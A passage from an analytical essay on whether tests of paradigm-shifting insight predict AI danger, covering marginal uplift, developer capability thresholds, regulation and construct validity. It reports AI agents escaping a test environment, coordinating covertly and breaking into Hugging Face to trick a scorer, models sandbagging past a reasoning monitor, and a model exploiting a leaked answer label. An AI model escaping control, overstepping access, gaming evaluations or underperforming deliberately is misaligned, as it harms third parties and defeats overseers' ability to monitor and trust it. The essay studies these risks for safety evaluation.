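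If no specific defence is possible, the remaining options are drastic. Bostrom says that coping in general with easily used black balls would require constant, worldwide surveillance. A reader replying to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of his argument, points out that critics often mistake this for a broader claim. The reader says Bostrom thinks mass surveillance would be necessary if a single malicious use of some biotechnology could kill billions, and that he also discusses its downsides.

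### What the system adds to what people already have

An idea usually isn't enough by itself to cause harm, though the four premises treat it as if it nearly were. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, explains why. It says a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. CSIS pictures the path as a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the rungs are what the actor needs to get there, such as expertise, money, materials, equipment and access. A model can add some of the missing rungs.

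Suppose that causing serious harm takes ten steps, and that a government laboratory can already carry out nine of them while an untrained individual can carry out two. A model that supplies one missing step enables the laboratory to cause the harm but leaves the individual seven steps short. The marginal risk, meaning the risk that the model adds to what the actor could already do, is large for the laboratory and close to zero for the individual. If the model supplied a step that the laboratory could already carry out, it would add no risk there either.

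A new idea could also lower the ability needed to cause great harm, which the ladder doesn't easily show. In Bostrom's imagined history, the discovery of an easy way to build a nuclear bomb lowers the ability needed until almost everyone has it, without making anyone more capable. This is the main reason insight deserves separate attention. A model that explains known methods well can help more people meet the existing requirements, but finding a method with much lower requirements takes a new idea. Most new ideas, even great ones, don't lead to such a method.

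An insight score does not provide any of the information that CSIS wants evaluators to collect. According to CSIS, they should first specify the harmful outcome, the actor and what the actor already has. They should then identify the obstacle the model removes, the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or expertise, and the constraints that remain. They should also ask whether the same ability helps defenders.

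### Three routes to harm

*Biological and chemical threats.* *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, distinguishes two dangers. AI might enable non-experts to make existing weapons, or it might help experts create novel ones. Only the second danger has much to do with insight. The study places this danger in a wider class of dangerous AI capabilities, which it describes as "low-probability but high-impact".

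An expert with a new idea for such a weapon would still need materials, a suitable laboratory, practical skill and time for repeated failures. The expert would also have to want to make the weapon and avoid being noticed. CSIS illustrates the work involved with a benign example from August 2026, in which researchers used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made nearly 300 of the thousands of designs, and 16 worked. The project needed specialists, laboratory equipment and extensive screening. CSIS concludes that such advances may strengthen a capable laboratory or an insider but are unlikely to let a novice make a weapon soon. An idea that removed the need for most of this work would change that conclusion, but nobody has shown that such an idea exists.

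*Cyberattacks.* A new attack strategy might defeat a whole class of defences at once. The attacker would need few physical materials, and a model can do much of the skilled work itself, because the planning, testing and attack all take place on computers. An attack would still require computing time, some way of reaching the target, and a person or system that intends to attack. CSIS considers cyber the area where threats are becoming real fastest, and notes that developers train models heavily on code, where success is easy to check. With few physical obstacles, a new idea can quickly lead to harm, but an attacker can also do a great deal with familiar ideas. A model could therefore become much more dangerous in this area without scoring any higher on a test of insight.

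*Discoveries in AI research.* An AI system might find a far better way to train AI systems, and the systems trained that way could make further discoveries. Of the three routes, a test of scientific insight comes closest here to measuring the ability that would make a system dangerous. Using the discovery would still take computing power, data, engineering skill and time for training runs. But it wouldn't require malicious intent, because a company would adopt a better method for ordinary commercial reasons.

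Faster AI research can cause harm indirectly, by producing abilities that people can't control or by giving them less time to prepare. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that spreading systems with no direct harmful use can still be dangerous if they assist AI research, because more actors could then work at the frontier and a coordinated pause would be harder. A discovery that made training much cheaper would also shorten the time when only a few developers have a dangerous capability. But a lot of progress in AI comes from many small engineering improvements, so a system could speed up the field considerably without any paradigm-shifting ideas.

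### The break-in at Hugging Face

An event in July 2026 showed that AI systems can do harm without a scientific revolution. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face reported an intrusion by an autonomous AI system but did not know whose it was. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible and announced this the next day.

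*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes two longer accounts published on 26 August, one by OpenAI and the other by METR and Redwood Research, which studies the control of AI systems. METR and Redwood identified about 1,200 agents that had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had been testing the agents on a benchmark of software security problems, some of which may have been impossible to solve.

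According to early accounts, including the one from CSIS, the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. METR and Redwood concluded that by then the agents could already produce an answer for any task, and that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting their answers as legitimate.

Hugging Face found that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no sign of tampering with its public models. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI describes the break-in as the most severe activity of this kind that it has identified from its models. The damage was far below anything Bostrom would call devastation, but it harmed a company that had no part in the test.

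SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a July commentary for security professionals, sums up the technical side: "The techniques were mundane; the autonomy was not." The agents exploited at least one previously unknown software flaw, but security researchers routinely find such flaws, and in Boden's terms this was exploratory creativity at most. A low score for paradigm-shifting insight would have given false reassurance, because the agents' persistence, coordination and willingness to cheat, along with OpenAI's poor monitoring, all contributed more than insight did.

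Opinions differ on how much the newest models added. In Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026), Matt Suiche, an engineer at an AI security company, says that technology available well outside the leading laboratories could already carry out such breaches. He says his company's agents had achieved similar results without the latest models. If he is right, the most advanced models added less risk than the headlines implied. His company does, however, have a commercial interest in the subject.

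Defenders gained from AI too. Hugging Face used a model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to a model it could run on its own computers. Both sides had the same ability, but the defenders lost time getting access to it.

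California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The attorney general alleges inadequate testing and safeguards, and describes the break-in as one of at least 80 cyber incidents. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

The episode does not support a forecast of either catastrophe or safety. *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero. The article adds that this is his personal estimate, and that measuring containment failures does not yield a rate for future catastrophes.

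### Deep ideas that harm nobody, and whether insight transfers

Insight can also be harmless. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s joined distant parts of mathematics, and nobody has found a way to hurt people with it. If an AI system produced a theorem of that depth, it would deserve a high mark for insight, but the theorem would not bring any actor closer to any of CSIS's gates.

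Pure mathematics can sometimes be dangerous. G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike use for the theory of numbers, but decades later it became a basis for the encryption that protects banks and armies. A fast method for splitting large numbers into their prime factors would break much of that encryption. The threat would come from what the method allowed people to do, regardless of how deep the mathematics behind it was.

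People who worry about insight can reasonably reply that the theorem, though harmless in itself, matters as a sign of a more general ability. A system that can overturn one field may also be able to see past accepted frameworks in others, including fields where new ideas are dangerous.

Whether this is right depends on how well insight transfers between fields, and human history gives mixed evidence. Newton transformed both physics and mathematics, but his years of work on alchemy produced nothing comparable. The way language models are trained gives another reason to doubt that insight transfers well. Developers can train them intensively in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers, but most of biology has no such quick check. CSIS states that as models become more intelligent, they do not become more dangerous evenly across domains.

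To support the reply, researchers would have to test many models in fields that are far apart and see whether insight in one predicts insight in another. A correlation would not be enough, because larger models tend to do better at almost everything, and two insight scores could rise together just because both reflect size and general knowledge. They would need to compare models of similar general ability, or train a model to have better ideas in one field only and see whether its ideas in the other improved.

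At least one of the fields would also have to resemble a dangerous one, for example by including safe laboratory problems that require the same kind of reasoning. If success in mathematics predicted success on those problems, a mathematical insight score would be relevant to safety, though it still wouldn't show whether anyone had the materials, access or intent to cause harm.

### Harm that needs several abilities at once

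In many catastrophe scenarios, an AI system needs more than insight. It might have to escape its developer's control, deceive people, obtain money and computers, and carry out a long plan without being caught. Some people who worry about AI takeover argue that, because a system may need all of these abilities together, steady progress on each could produce a sudden increase in danger.

Suppose that a harmful plan has five steps, each of which requires a different ability. If a system succeeds at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes the plan with probability p⁵. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the chance of completing the plan from about 3 to 8 per cent, while raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it from about 33 to 59 per cent. The second gain is more than five times larger, although each ability improves by the same amount in both cases.

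The effect is stronger when one ability lags behind. If four of the steps succeed 95 per cent of the time and the fifth only 10 per cent, the plan works about 8 per cent of the time. If the fifth then improves to 90 per cent, that rises to 73 per cent. Before then, testers might have spent years studying the other four abilities and found no system that could complete the plan. An insight score would give excellent warning if insight were the lagging ability, but if it were something else, such as avoiding detection, the score might not change while the plan's chance of success rose ninefold.

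These figures assume that the steps are independent and that the system gets one attempt at each. If a system tended to succeed at all five steps or fail at all five, its chance of completing the plan would be close to its chance of completing one step, and much of the suddenness would disappear. If it could try each step three times, with a 50 per cent chance each time, it would complete the plan about 51 per cent of the time instead of 3 per cent. Good monitoring could prevent the extra attempts without reducing the system's ability. A human accomplice could raise the chance of success by supplying an ability the system lacks.

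Insight could well be one of the five abilities. Suppose two systems get the same insight score because each succeeds 90 per cent of the time at the step that requires it. If one succeeds half the time at each of the other four steps, it completes the plan in about 6 per cent of attempts, while a system that succeeds 90 per cent of the time at each of those steps completes it in 59 per cent.

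## How developers and regulators define capability thresholds

Several AI developers have promised to act if a model could help create something both new and dangerous, but none has promised to act on a model's insight as such. The promises appear in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which the companies write and revise themselves. If a model exceeds a certain level of capability, the developer introduces stricter safeguards, a conditional form that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes as "if-then".

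### The parts of a threshold

A complete threshold specifies a harm, an actor, an ability, a baseline for comparison, the evidence used to decide whether a model has the ability, and the safeguard that applies if it does. Anthropic's threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, is fairly clear about the harm and the actor. The harm is the use of a weapon "with serious potential for catastrophic damages", and the actors are individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A model has the relevant ability if it can "significantly help" them make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it.

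Anthropic doesn't state what it compares this help with, and the choice of baseline can change the measured uplift. Suppose that each of five successive models raises a novice's chance of making a weapon by 2 percentage points, taking it from 1 to 11 per cent. A developer that compares each model with the previous one will measure an uplift of only 2 points every time, even though the fifth model adds 10 points compared with the tools available before the first. OpenAI chose a fixed baseline for its equivalent threshold, the tools available in 2021.

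Threshold definitions are vaguest about what evidence would show that a model has crossed one. Anthropic used to name its tests in advance. In October 2024 it switched to making an affirmative case that a model is far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests might miss new risks or indicate danger too early. Anthropic now says it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will be decisive. The company can therefore drop a test that has become too easy, but outsiders don't know beforehand what result would count as crossing a threshold.

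Anthropic responds to CB-1 with classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, controls on who may bypass them, and defences against theft of the model. For CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, it promises protections at least as strong across a wider range of uses. It recommends further measures for the whole industry, including security roughly at a level that the research organisation RAND designed to withstand most operations by leading state hackers. But Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

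### The thresholds in force

The companies' thresholds for chemical and biological weapons differ in whom they consider and what they compare the model with.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What becomes possible | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Developing a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completing the full production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention | Not stated |
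| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Making or obtaining, and deploying, a potentially catastrophic weapon | Not stated |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Developing and deploying a novel weapon without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" in reference scenarios | Not stated |

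CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Google DeepMind's entry uses the September 2025 wording. In that version, the company identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then defines each "Critical Capability Level" as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to follow one. In April 2026 it added "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain domains (Google DeepMind 2025, updated since publication), including one for stealth and situational awareness.

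For cyberattacks, OpenAI's High level covers models that remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if, without help, it can produce working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.) A model is also Critical if it can devise and execute "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold is worded more loosely, and a model meets it by providing enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale.

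All three companies also have thresholds for AI research. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its effect, compared with 2024, is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". The Critical level is fully automated AI research, and one sign of it would be several months of sustained progress at five times the 2024 pace, measured by the time needed for a generation's worth of model improvement. Google DeepMind's 2025 version has one level for a model that substantially accelerates AI progress and another for a model that could replace any Google team working to improve AI, at about the same cost.

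Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met if either its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress undergoes a "dramatic acceleration". The second condition requires that the rate of progress double, that the company plausibly attribute the doubling in large part to automation, and that further acceleration seem likely to follow. If effective computing power, which counts both hardware and better methods, grows 9-fold in a normal year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double the rate.

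Anthropic clarified in a July 2026 revision that AI tools would not cross the threshold if they only offset a slowdown in AI progress. If progress would have slowed by half without the tools, and they made up the whole loss, they would have doubled the speed of research without accelerating the overall trend. The threshold therefore measures changes in the field's pace and is a poor measure of how good the model's own ideas are.

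The choice of harms is contested too. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) describes Google's threshold for "harmful manipulation", in which someone uses a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of harms in April 2025, saying it didn't fit the criteria for severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but doesn't think that relieves OpenAI of responsibility.

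OpenAI's levels may soon change. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026, after concluding that its Astra model might have reached Critical for cyber. OpenAI still used the old levels to classify Astra in September and, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, to rate another model, GPT-6 Cyber, Critical on 5 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new procedures such as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company does not appear to have published new capability levels by that date.

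### What European and Californian rules require

The law mostly lets developers set their own thresholds. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Violations can cost up to $1 million each.

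SB 53, a California law, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. OpenAI sets a much higher bar for severe harm, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53 without causing severe harm as OpenAI defines it.

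Developers can use the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers who sign must consider four risks in particular: CBRN weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber operations and harmful manipulation. They can decide what risk is acceptable by defining measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. They must also try seriously to elicit the model's capabilities and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators.

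OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May explaining how its practices meet these legal requirements, but said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation. Neither the Code nor SB 53 sets a level of scientific ability at which a developer must stop. Their compute thresholds determine which developers the rules cover, and a model trained with 10²⁶ operations may be no better at producing new ideas than one trained with half as many.

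### Thresholds that mention novelty

Novelty matters in three of these thresholds: Anthropic's CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical levels for biology and cyber. Each ties novelty to a harmful result. CB-2 requires a weapon that could have consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. OpenAI's biological level requires the new threat to be highly dangerous, and its cyber level requires new strategies to work against hardened targets. None of the companies' thresholds depends on a general insight score.

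CB-2 doesn't require paradigm-shifting insight either. A model would cross it if it could "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of novel weapons, so that a well-resourced team no longer had to recruit a world-leading specialist. Anthropic suggests there are perhaps hundreds of such specialists. Few of them, if any, have overturned a field. A team might also produce a novel weapon by modifying a known virus. The weapon would be new in history but wouldn't change biology's framework, so in Boden's terms it would be a product of exploratory creativity.

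OpenAI comes closest to treating insight as a danger in itself. Its list of bottlenecks for the Critical biological level includes "creative ideation", which means coming up with a new threat. Tests of this step would have something in common with insight tests, provided they asked for ideas an attacker could use. But the four tests OpenAI now uses for this level all concern biological design and prediction.

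### Two decisions about Claude

Anthropic's 2026 decisions about CB-2 show how much the wording of a threshold matters. In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, the report on the model's tests and safeguards published with it, Anthropic said that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2.

The two statements are compatible. Suppose a team needs a leading specialist and two years to develop a weapon. A model that cuts the time to one year has helped the team a great deal, but it has not crossed the threshold if the team still needs the specialist.

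Anthropic had adopted this wording only two weeks earlier, on 26 May. The previous version focused on helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change. Under that version, Anthropic would have found it harder to reconcile its finding about Mythos 5 with a verdict of "not crossed", though the verdict would still have depended on how much harm the weapon could do. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat it is worried about. This is a reasonable motive, because almost any good research assistant significantly helps a team of experts. But a developer that redefines a threshold just before deciding whether a model has crossed it invites suspicion, even if its reasons are sound.

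In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and that there had been no sustained doubling of the speed of AI research. These findings involve a lot of expert judgement because Anthropic's policy attaches no test scores to the thresholds. For CB-2, evaluators must judge whether good answers and successful designs demonstrate the expertise of a leading specialist. The speed of research is easier to observe, but Anthropic must still estimate how fast it would have been without AI and what caused any change.

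In February, Anthropic decided that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force. Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed it was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company didn't want to rely on those assessments alone, so it also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. It had promised such reports for every new model that was clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

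### OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives numerical cut scores for most of its tests. OpenAI calls these "indicative thresholds" and combines the test results with expert judgement. It rated Astra High for biological and chemical capability, Critical for cyber, and below High for AI self-improvement.

For the High biological level, OpenAI used four sets of questions about laboratory work, and Astra passed the cut score on three. One set contains 322 virology problems from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. Thirty-six expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on these problems. OpenAI set the cut at 31 per cent, about the level of the top fifth of the experts, and Astra scored 55.78 per cent. Astra fell short on the set covering errors in published protocols, where it scored 41.36 per cent against a cut of 54 per cent.

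The treatment of refusals decided the result on another of the four, a set of 60 multiple-choice questions. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63 per cent, which was below the cut-off of 80 per cent. OpenAI counts refusals as correct because they may conceal knowledge that someone could extract, and Astra's 16 refusals raised its score to 90 per cent. This adjustment is sensible if the aim is to avoid underestimating a dangerous ability, but a model could reach the cut-off by refusing more often, even if its knowledge had not increased.

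OpenAI's tests for the Critical biological level are closer to original science. In one, the model predicts which engineered variants of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble best. Astra scored 0.528, where 1 is a perfect ranking and the cutoff is 0.600. In another, the model predicts how single changes to a human protein affect its function. Astra's predictions accounted for 40 per cent of the variation in the results, below the cutoff of 60 per cent. Astra also fell short on the other two tests, which cover whether certain bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of different mammals and how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve.

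These tests have the advantage of using real experimental data, most of it unpublished. But they are only stand-ins for designing a weapon, and OpenAI says the three newest cut scores were difficult to set. It based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Low scores on all four tests are some evidence that Astra cannot design new biological threats, although the tests cover only part of what an attacker would have to do.

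In August, OpenAI said that Astra's early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyber capabilities, and it began tightening its safeguards without waiting for proof. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. Astra got a perfect score on one benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but it had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it recalled. OpenAI then built a version of the benchmark from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training cutoff, and Astra still did much better than its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

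The most important evidence came from OpenAI's security experts. They gave Astra the source code of a well-defended browser, standard research tools and up to 64 assisting agents, and supervised the work without offering ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that this build lacked some of the browser's usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary account on a hardened operating system and gained full control in less than 12 hours.

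These results are impressive, but the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI had to judge how far success on a few targets would extend to others. Tests by an outside company, Irregular, gave partial support for extending the results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

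OpenAI explained its decision by stressing Astra's ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them without guidance, which matches the part of the threshold about zero-day exploits. OpenAI didn't need to show that Astra could devise novel strategies, so the decision isn't evidence that a model becomes dangerous when it becomes insightful.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September although the model had reached Critical. Before the release, it paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, added monitoring that can halt unauthorised actions, and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. As part of its case for release, OpenAI cited tests of propensity, which tempted models to break into surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none.

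### What each kind of evidence can show

Question sets are cheap and easy to repeat, and developers can compare the results with those of human experts. But they test only what a model knows, and an attacker also has to put that knowledge into practice. They also quickly become too easy. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four sets for the High biological level because models now do so well on them.

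Simulated tasks come closer to real work, although a flaw in the set-up can reveal the answer. OpenAI retired a test in which the model had to find the one protein out of five that would bind to a target. The model was not supposed to know how many were right, but some early versions of Astra inferred this from a software label containing "single_true".

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get a model to do something harmful or watch it attempt a realistic attack. This can uncover abilities that no fixed test covers, but the results depend on which specialists take part and how long they have. A working attack on a real browser proves the ability exists, while specialists who find nothing may have run out of time.

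A model could also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on any of these tests. OpenAI asked Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes. OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably, though these results don't show that Astra held back in its other tests.

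Observed research speed avoids some of these problems because it measures what models do in actual work. Its main weakness is that a company may already have trained the systems it was worried about by the time it can see that the pace of progress has doubled for a sustained period. Anthropic's threshold therefore also covers a doubling that the company expects but has not yet observed. OpenAI relies more on tests that might give earlier warning. In one of these, Astra resolved 32 of 41 real problems from the company's own research experiments, which was below the cutoff for High.

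### A controlled trial with novices

The most direct evidence of uplift comes from controlled trials. Hong and colleagues published the most relevant one, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The participants then attempted laboratory tasks that modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

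The models made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 participants with access to them (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). The group with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, such as growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times.

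So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a fairly large effect. By a rough calculation, the models' true effect on the completion rate for the core sequence could be anywhere from a decrease of 9 percentage points to an increase of 6. An increase of 6 points would nearly double the internet group's success rate.

By mid-2025, leading models had outscored most expert virologists on SecureBio's questions, yet novices in the trial who could consult such models were no more likely to complete the whole sequence than those who couldn't. They may not have known what to ask, or they may have lacked manual skills that a model can't teach in writing. A developer that relied on the questions alone would probably have overestimated the uplift at that time.

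The result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are more capable and can guide a person through longer tasks. OpenAI says that further laboratory studies might change its decision to treat Astra as High. But repeating the trial for every new model would be expensive, and several new models can appear before one trial is complete.

The trial's participants were novices following known methods, so its results are relevant to CB-1 and OpenAI's High level but not to novel weapons. In an equivalent trial for CB-2, well-funded expert teams would have to use a model to try to design a new agent capable of killing on the scale of COVID-19. No responsible institution would allow this, so evidence about novel weapons will have to come from safe substitutes, and someone will have to judge how closely they resemble the real task.

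### Developers as their own judges

The companies that define these thresholds also choose the tests, interpret the results and profit from releasing the models. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the April 2026 version an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them, but both bodies are part of OpenAI.

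Commercial competition adds to the concern. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. Who does the assessing is also disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

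The companies reply that nobody can write a precise threshold years before the relevant models exist, so they need the freedom to correct mistakes. CB-2 and Anthropic's AI research threshold both proved hard to define, which supports this argument. The companies also reply that outsiders already check some of the work. SecureBio and Irregular tested Astra before its release, and 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists attended a workshop where OpenAI refined its account of the main biological bottlenecks.

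Anthropic has set out in more detail how external review should work. Its reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish their disagreements. But its policy guarantees a full review only when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the company has removed important information from the public version of the report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can request one at other times. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

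Outside testers are also limited by their time and access. UK AISI examined how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning and found that the model had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. But AISI could not finish testing Astra's behavior in longer tasks, so it made no overall claim about whether monitoring would work.

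## What construct validity requires of an insight score

Nobody can directly observe paradigm-shifting insight in a language model. Testers use a model's answers and marks to infer how much of the ability it has. Psychologists have had the same difficulty for more than a century with attributes such as intelligence and anxiety. They call these unobserved attributes constructs, and much of what they have learned about measuring them applies to insight tests.

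### Repeatable scores that measure the wrong thing

A test is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result. Some nineteenth-century scientists ranked people's intelligence by skull size. A careful measurer could get nearly the same figure twice, but that figure was a poor guide to how well anyone could think.

An insight score could have the same fault. Suppose that an AI judge tends to give long answers higher marks. A wordy model will do well every time, and repeating the test won't expose the problem. Each model's score then has three parts:

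score = insight + steady irrelevant influences + noise

Suppose insight accounts for 10 per cent of the variation in scores between models, other stable differences for 80 per cent and noise for 10 per cent, and that the three are independent. The test's reliability is then 0.90, because 90 per cent of the variation would recur if the test were repeated. Averaging 100 runs would remove nearly all the noise and raise the reliability to 0.999, but insight would still account for only about 11 per cent of the variation.

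Low reliability can mislead too. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the usual idea of reliability assumes a subject that stays the same between measurements, whereas AI systems can change internally in ways outsiders can't observe. If a company updates a model between two runs without announcing it, a difference in scores may come from the update but look like a fault in the test.

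*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) places reliability and validity on a continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by very similar methods, and validity is agreement between attempts that use very different ones. Three AI judges that learned from much the same text are similar methods, so their agreement about a model's insight would mostly be evidence that the marking is reliable. Agreement between an AI judge and a laboratory experiment would be better evidence of validity.

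### Four accounts of validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with attributes that no single outcome defines. For example, sweating palms, poor concentration and a friend's impression are all signs of anxiety, but none of them is anxiety itself. Cronbach and Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of laws connecting it with other constructs and with observable things. Researchers derive predictions from the network and check whether test scores fit them.

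For insight, one prediction from the network might be that a model's score rises after it practises questioning assumptions, but barely rises after it memorises more facts. If such predictions kept failing, the test's makers would have to give up their interpretation of the score. But Cronbach and Meehl also argued that a construct can't be publicly validated unless the people using it accept substantially the same network. Kuhn, Boden, and Benrimoh and colleagues would classify some discoveries differently, so evidence that satisfies one of them may not satisfy the others.

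In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test itself. On this view, an insight score could be valid for choosing a model to assist physicists but invalid for deciding whether to release the same model to the public.

Messick named two main threats to validity. A test may leave out important parts of the construct, which he called construct underrepresentation, or its scores may depend on something unrelated to the construct, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. A test that requires a long derivation could penalise a model that has the right idea but makes an algebra mistake. A familiar phrase in the question could raise a model's score by helping it remember the answer.

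Michael Kane, another specialist in educational testing, turned this view into a procedure. Whoever proposes a use for a score writes out every inference between the marked answers and the decision, then looks for evidence on each, paying most attention to the doubtful ones. The commentator's four-step argument from a score of 18 to a halt is a chain of this kind. Kane's approach suits a young field because it requires only an explicit claim, not an agreed theory of insight. It works badly if the person writing out the chain omits an awkward step.

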